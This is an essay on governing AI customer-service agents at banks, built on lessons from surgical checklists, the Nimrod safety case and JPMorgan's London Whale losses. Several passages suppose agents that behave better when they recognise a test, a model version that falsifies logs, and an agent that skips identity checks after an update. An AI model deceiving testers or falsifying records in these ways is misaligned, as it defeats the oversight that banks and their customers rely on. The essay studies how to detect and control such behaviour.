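When a bank turns a researcher's warning into a control, a named person becomes responsible for it. Until then, the warning can circulate for months without anyone having to act on it. The OCC's framework suggests naming accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI, and FSI-AgentGov has a control for finding agents left without an owner, for example when an employee leaves. If the head of customer operations owns the test of how an agent behaves when watched and unwatched, they are responsible for a late result.

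The control also needs an inventory of agents, which is a big job. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees at the bank BNY are building agents on its internal platform. If the inventory records model versions and a developer discloses that one version falsifies logs, the bank can find every affected agent the same day. Without the inventory, staff would have to ask each department and might get incomplete answers.

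The bank can also put in writing who may suspend the agent at any hour without asking permission, and then test how many minutes that takes. Hsu and colleagues would go further with any agent whose limits nobody has specified, requiring the firm to fix the problem, suspend the agent or document that it accepts a high risk. Any of these is better than letting the agent run because nobody has decided.

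Alignment researchers may value the incident records most, since researchers outside the bank rarely see such data. Under the OCC's framework, internal reports may include incidents, exceptions to controls and payments to compensate customers. A year of dated records might show that the agent started skipping identity checks the week after a model update, which a single incident couldn't show.

Finally, a control has a budget. If each of the 200 disguised sessions takes half an hour to prepare, run and review, the test takes 100 hours a quarter, or about a fifth of one employee's time over a year. That is modest for an agent that can send money, but much more than a concern would get if nobody were assigned to it. The bank can justify that time without a green cell. The head of customer operations can own a grey cell, pay for the next test, and keep the agent's transfer limit low until the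 results improve.

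## What does the record of checklists, audits and risk models show?

Hospitals, armed forces and banks have long used checklists, safety cases and risk models. These have sometimes reduced harm and sometimes only produced records, and it was seldom possible to tell from the paperwork which was happening. Researchers dispute even the most impressive results, which come from a surgical checklist.

### Two studies of one surgical checklist

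The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include checking that the team has the right patient, that any antibiotics were given within the past hour, and that no sponge is left inside. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals introduced the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) did the same for 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had decided to publish how often each hospital used it.

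| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
| Share who went home the same day | About 10% | About 61% |
| Compliance | Staff took all six tracked steps for 57% of patients | Hospitals reported at least 98% |

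The eight-hospital study had better outcomes than the Ontario study but recorded lower compliance. The compliance figures measure different things, since researchers in the eight hospitals recorded whether staff took particular steps, while Ontario's hospitals reported whether they had completed the checklist. Even so, a manager who saw only these figures would have wrongly concluded that the checklist worked better in Ontario.

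Haynes and colleagues report that complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5% at one hospital in a poorer country after it introduced a checklist. Nearly all of that fall was in wound infections, and the share of patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%. The checklist could plausibly have prevented infections by making timely antibiotics more common. Yet no patient there received all six tracked steps, before or after, so a dashboard cell for full compliance would have stayed red throughout.

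At another hospital, staff took all six steps for 94% of patients before the checklist and continued to do so afterward, but complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The briefings that came with the checklist may have helped, or the drop may have had nothing to do with the checklist.

### Why did Ontario see so little?

Ontario's hospitals may have completed the form without changing much else. In the eight-hospital study, each site had a local leader and a full-time data collector, and learned about its own weaknesses before introducing the checklist. Three of the eight changed where they gave antibiotics. Ontario required no formal team training. Lucian Leape, a Harvard expert on patient safety, doubted the Ontario hospitals' reports of near-perfect compliance, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where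 staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations.

Poor introduction of the checklist can't fully explain the lack of gains in Ontario, though, because 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of special programme or training. In Global News' *No gains from use of safe surgery checklist in Ont., study suggests*, Jason Leitch of Scotland's health service said the lesson was about implementation, "not that the checklist is garbage". Scotland had cut surgical deaths by 23% in six years, but it had used a package of measures, and surgical outcomes tend to improve over time anyway.

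The earlier study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no control group, and its staff may have performed better because they knew they were being observed, which is known as the Hawthorne effect. Haynes and colleagues found that complications fell whether or not a researcher was in the room, but everyone still knew that the hospital was taking part in a study.

Gawande, a surgeon whose team helped develop the checklist, thought the Ontario study might have covered too few operations, too few complex cases and too short a period, according to Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change*. Urbach and colleagues had already argued in their paper that more than 200,000 operations were enough to detect effects as large as those in earlier studies. The study was big enough to detect large effects but too small to reliably detect slight ones. Its data are consistent with a fall in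 the odds of death of about a fifth at most, which rules out anything like a halving of deaths. But to have an 80% chance of confirming a real fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65%, a simple comparison would need roughly 290,000 operations in each period, nearly three times what the study had. If that fall was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

The studies' findings for rich countries conflict less than their headlines suggest. In the four richer hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a drop that could also have been due to chance. The checklist probably helps a lot where staff were omitting something important, and only a little, if at all, elsewhere.

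### A safety case that listed the fatal hazard

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod maritime patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe. All 14 people aboard died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft had a safety case, which had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

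The fire hazard had its own number in that safety case, H73. In the inquiry's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave describes how it got past three organisations:

- BAE Systems, which did most of the work, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73 was both. At the handover it gave the impression that it had finished the job.
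- The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully. It later rated H73 "Tolerable".
- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without having read any of the reports.

The safety case had an author, a customer and an independent reviewer. That would look like a respectable system of checks on an organisation chart, but each could assume that another had examined the work. The engineers and crews who worked with the aircraft had no part in the safety case, and few knew it existed.

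Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. He concluded that the fuel most likely came from an overflow during air-to-air refuelling. BAE's predecessor fitted the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, twenty years after the aircraft entered service. The 30-year record was therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because more than half of it came from before that change.

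In his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave listed twelve common failings of military safety cases. For example, writers set out to show that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe, and auditors checked the process instead of the substance. He wanted the military to call the documents "risk cases" and to have the people who fly and maintain the aircraft help write them. Ryan Greenblatt prefers risk reports to AI safety cases for much the same reason.

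### A risk model that halved the risk overnight

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies seem likely to repay their debts. The press called the trader behind the trades the "London Whale". This account comes from the US Senate's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), for which investigators collected nearly 90,000 documents.

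The traders worked for the office that invested the bank's spare deposits. In January 2012 their portfolio exceeded the value-at-risk limits of both the office and the whole bank. Analysts had concluded that the existing model overstated risk, and the bank hurriedly adopted a new one in late January, while the office was still over its limit. Reported value-at-risk immediately fell by half. That ended the breach and left room for more trading, since halving the measured risk lets a portfolio double in size under the same limit.

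The portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in that quarter. The bank told investors that the office's value-at-risk was $67 million, only $3 million more than the quarter before, and didn't mention the new model. In May it went back to the old model after finding that the new one depended on error-prone manual data entry and contained mistakes in its formulas and calculations.

A competent validator could have found those mistakes by independently recalculating a few days' figures. The timing should have been just as suspicious. If a unit wants to keep trading and a new model brings it back within its limit, that model needs a stricter review than one introduced when the unit is under no such pressure. The year before, American regulators had issued guidance on model risk that included the principle of effective challenge.

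Other risk measures gave good warnings in this case, so it doesn't show that risk models are useless. In February one of them projected a possible yearly loss of $6.3 billion, very close to the eventual loss, and staff dismissed it as "garbage". Between January and April the office broke its risk limits and advisories more than 330 times. Managers mostly ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit. The OCC, the bank's main regulator, received reports of breaches and notice of the new model but asked about neither.

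The traders also valued their own positions. In mid-March they reported losses of $161 million for the year, but a private spreadsheet showed losses of $593 million using the midpoint of market prices, as the office had normally done before. Another part of JPMorgan priced identical contracts differently, and trading partners who noticed this objected to the office's prices. The disputes peaked at $690 million.

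Even then, the bank's controller reviewed the prices and largely upheld them, because nearly all fell within the permitted range. An auditor who checks an agent's refunds one at a time could miss its refund habit in the same way. The bank did not decide that the traders had mispriced the portfolio until June, when its investigators heard staff on recorded phone calls disparaging the prices they were reporting.

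### When checking becomes the product

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, offered a general explanation for such failures in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often can't judge an activity directly because it is too large or too technical, so they examine the system meant to control it, since a system leaves records. Organisations then put effort into producing records an auditor can check. The audit reassures everyone, and when something goes wrong, the usual response is to demand more auditing.

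Haddon-Cave found older evidence for this in an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector complained that audits "tended to chase paper trails" and that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. A bank's auditor would do the same by confirming that staff tested the agent every quarter without ever asking whether the agent could have recognised the test.

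*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) defines safety work as what an organisation does in the name of safety, such as holding meetings and completing forms, and the safety of work as the prevention of injury. Rae and Provan argue that because prevented injuries are very hard to measure, organisations rely on evidence of safety work instead. They add that a firm may need safety work even if the work prevents no injuries, because regulators and customers won't let the firm operate unless it looks careful.

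That theory describes how organisations behave, but it doesn't measure how much safety work is wasted. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) gives it some support. The study observed safety professionals at work and found that they often couldn't state an objective for their tasks. When their advice conflicted with line managers' objectives, the managers' objectives took priority. A bank could check for the first problem by asking the owner of each AI control what would go wrong if they stopped performing it.

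Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) complain in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* that the whole field is stagnating for lack of empirical progress. If few people have measured whether safety procedures work, nobody can say with much confidence whether most of them do.

### The case for keeping the procedures

Some of the industries with the most formal procedures are also among the safest. Commercial flying is far safer than it was fifty years ago, and rules cover nearly everything an airline does. This record counts in favor of formal procedures, but engines, navigation and training also improved over the same period, and there is no airline industry without the procedures to compare against. Sujan (2016) notes that the evidence for safety cases is also thin.

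Haddon-Cave himself calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the Nimrod's loss. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) takes this as support for the method. This defence can become impossible to refute, because anyone can blame a failure on poor execution, as some did in Ontario. It is convincing for the Nimrod because the inquiry identified the specific omission, which was the failure to assess H73, a hazard already on the list.

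Poor execution is hard to fix, however. After the inquiry, the British military kept safety cases and set up a new regulator for its aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority. The regulator's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* reports that its audits still found safety cases poorly defined and poorly understood. Too often they collected evidence without an argument to connect it.

The remaining argument is that nobody has anything better. The Military Aviation Authority describes the older alternative as piecemeal rules that followed each kind of accident. For AI agents, such rules would describe the failures of models that firms had already replaced. But the argument holds only if the activity has to go ahead. The RAF needed patrol aircraft, whereas a bank can decide that its agent won't send money to other banks.

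### What made the difference

The table sets out four conditions that were present in the better results or missing from the disasters.

| Condition | In the older cases | For the customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure changes the work | Hospitals moved antibiotics into the operating room; the Nimrod's hazards stayed "Open" | A refund waits until software has matched it to the ledger |
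| People who know the work take part | Surgical teams ran the checklist themselves; Nimrod crews had no say | Staff who handled refunds before the agent did help to design the tests |
| Someone else records the outcome | Trading partners challenged JPMorgan's prices | The bank counts losses from payment records and customers' reports |
| A bad result stops something | JPMorgan raised limits after breaches | Transfers stop at a set loss, and the team that wants them can't change the figure |

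The last condition implies that nobody may loosen a pass mark or replace a measure while the agent is failing it, unless an independent reviewer agrees. This rule would take almost no effort to adopt. Under it, JPMorgan's traders would have had to reduce their positions or persuade someone outside their office to approve the change.

These conditions come from very few cases and were chosen partly with hindsight. Inquiries follow disasters, so nobody has examined the many organisations whose paperwork was equally poor but whose aircraft landed safely. The cases show how a procedure can become a ritual, but not how often this happens.

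### Where AI agents are different

An aircraft or a faulty spreadsheet formula stays the same when someone inspects it. A careful examination of the Nimrod's hot pipe would have found the same pipe that was there in flight, so diligence would have been enough to find H73. But even a careful examination of an AI agent may produce a misleading result, because the agent may recognise the examination and behave better during it.

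Surgeons and traders are closer comparisons because people react to scrutiny. On 10 April 2012, the first trading day after newspapers identified JPMorgan as the bank behind the trades, its traders estimated the day's loss at $6 million. Ninety minutes later, after a confrontation between two of them, they raised the estimate to $400 million. One trader later said that staff had been scared to hide such a large loss at that moment. Publicity made them more honest, but by then the portfolio had lost more than $1 billion.

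The surgical checklist uses this reaction to being observed, because colleagues watch one another at every operation. A bank can do the same with refunds by monitoring them permanently. In a test before launch, however, the reaction is a problem, because the bank wants to know what the agent will do once the testers have gone.

Agents also change faster than aircraft. The hot pipe stayed where it was for decades, so even a safety case that took four years could have found it in time. In commercial aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline each make a separate safety argument. The Military Aviation Authority says this division works because airlines fly in a stable and well-understood setting. A developer, a software vendor and a bank could divide the work the same way, but the bank doesn't have such a setting if its vendor replaces the model every few months.

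Urbach and colleagues point out that nobody had shown the surgical checklist to work in a randomised trial, although such a trial was feasible. A bank could run one on its agent more cheaply than hospitals could. For example, the agent might have to complete a checklist before each refund, with a line confirming that the charge appears twice in the ledger. The agent would probably report full compliance, which would be about as uninformative as Ontario's 98%. But the bank could require the checklist in a random half of sessions and use the ledger to count undeserved refunds in both halves. If the checklist cut them from 2% of sessions to 1%, about 2,300 sessions in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. An agent with a million sessions a year handles the total of 4,600 in about two days.

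Transfers to other banks are too rare for this. To detect a fall in misdirected transfers from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the bank would need about 47,000 transfers in each half. At 100 transfers a day, that would take more than two and a half years, and the developer would have replaced the model several times by then. The bank has to choose its controls on transfers without waiting for results. That is a good reason to prefer controls it can check directly, such as a limit in the payment software.
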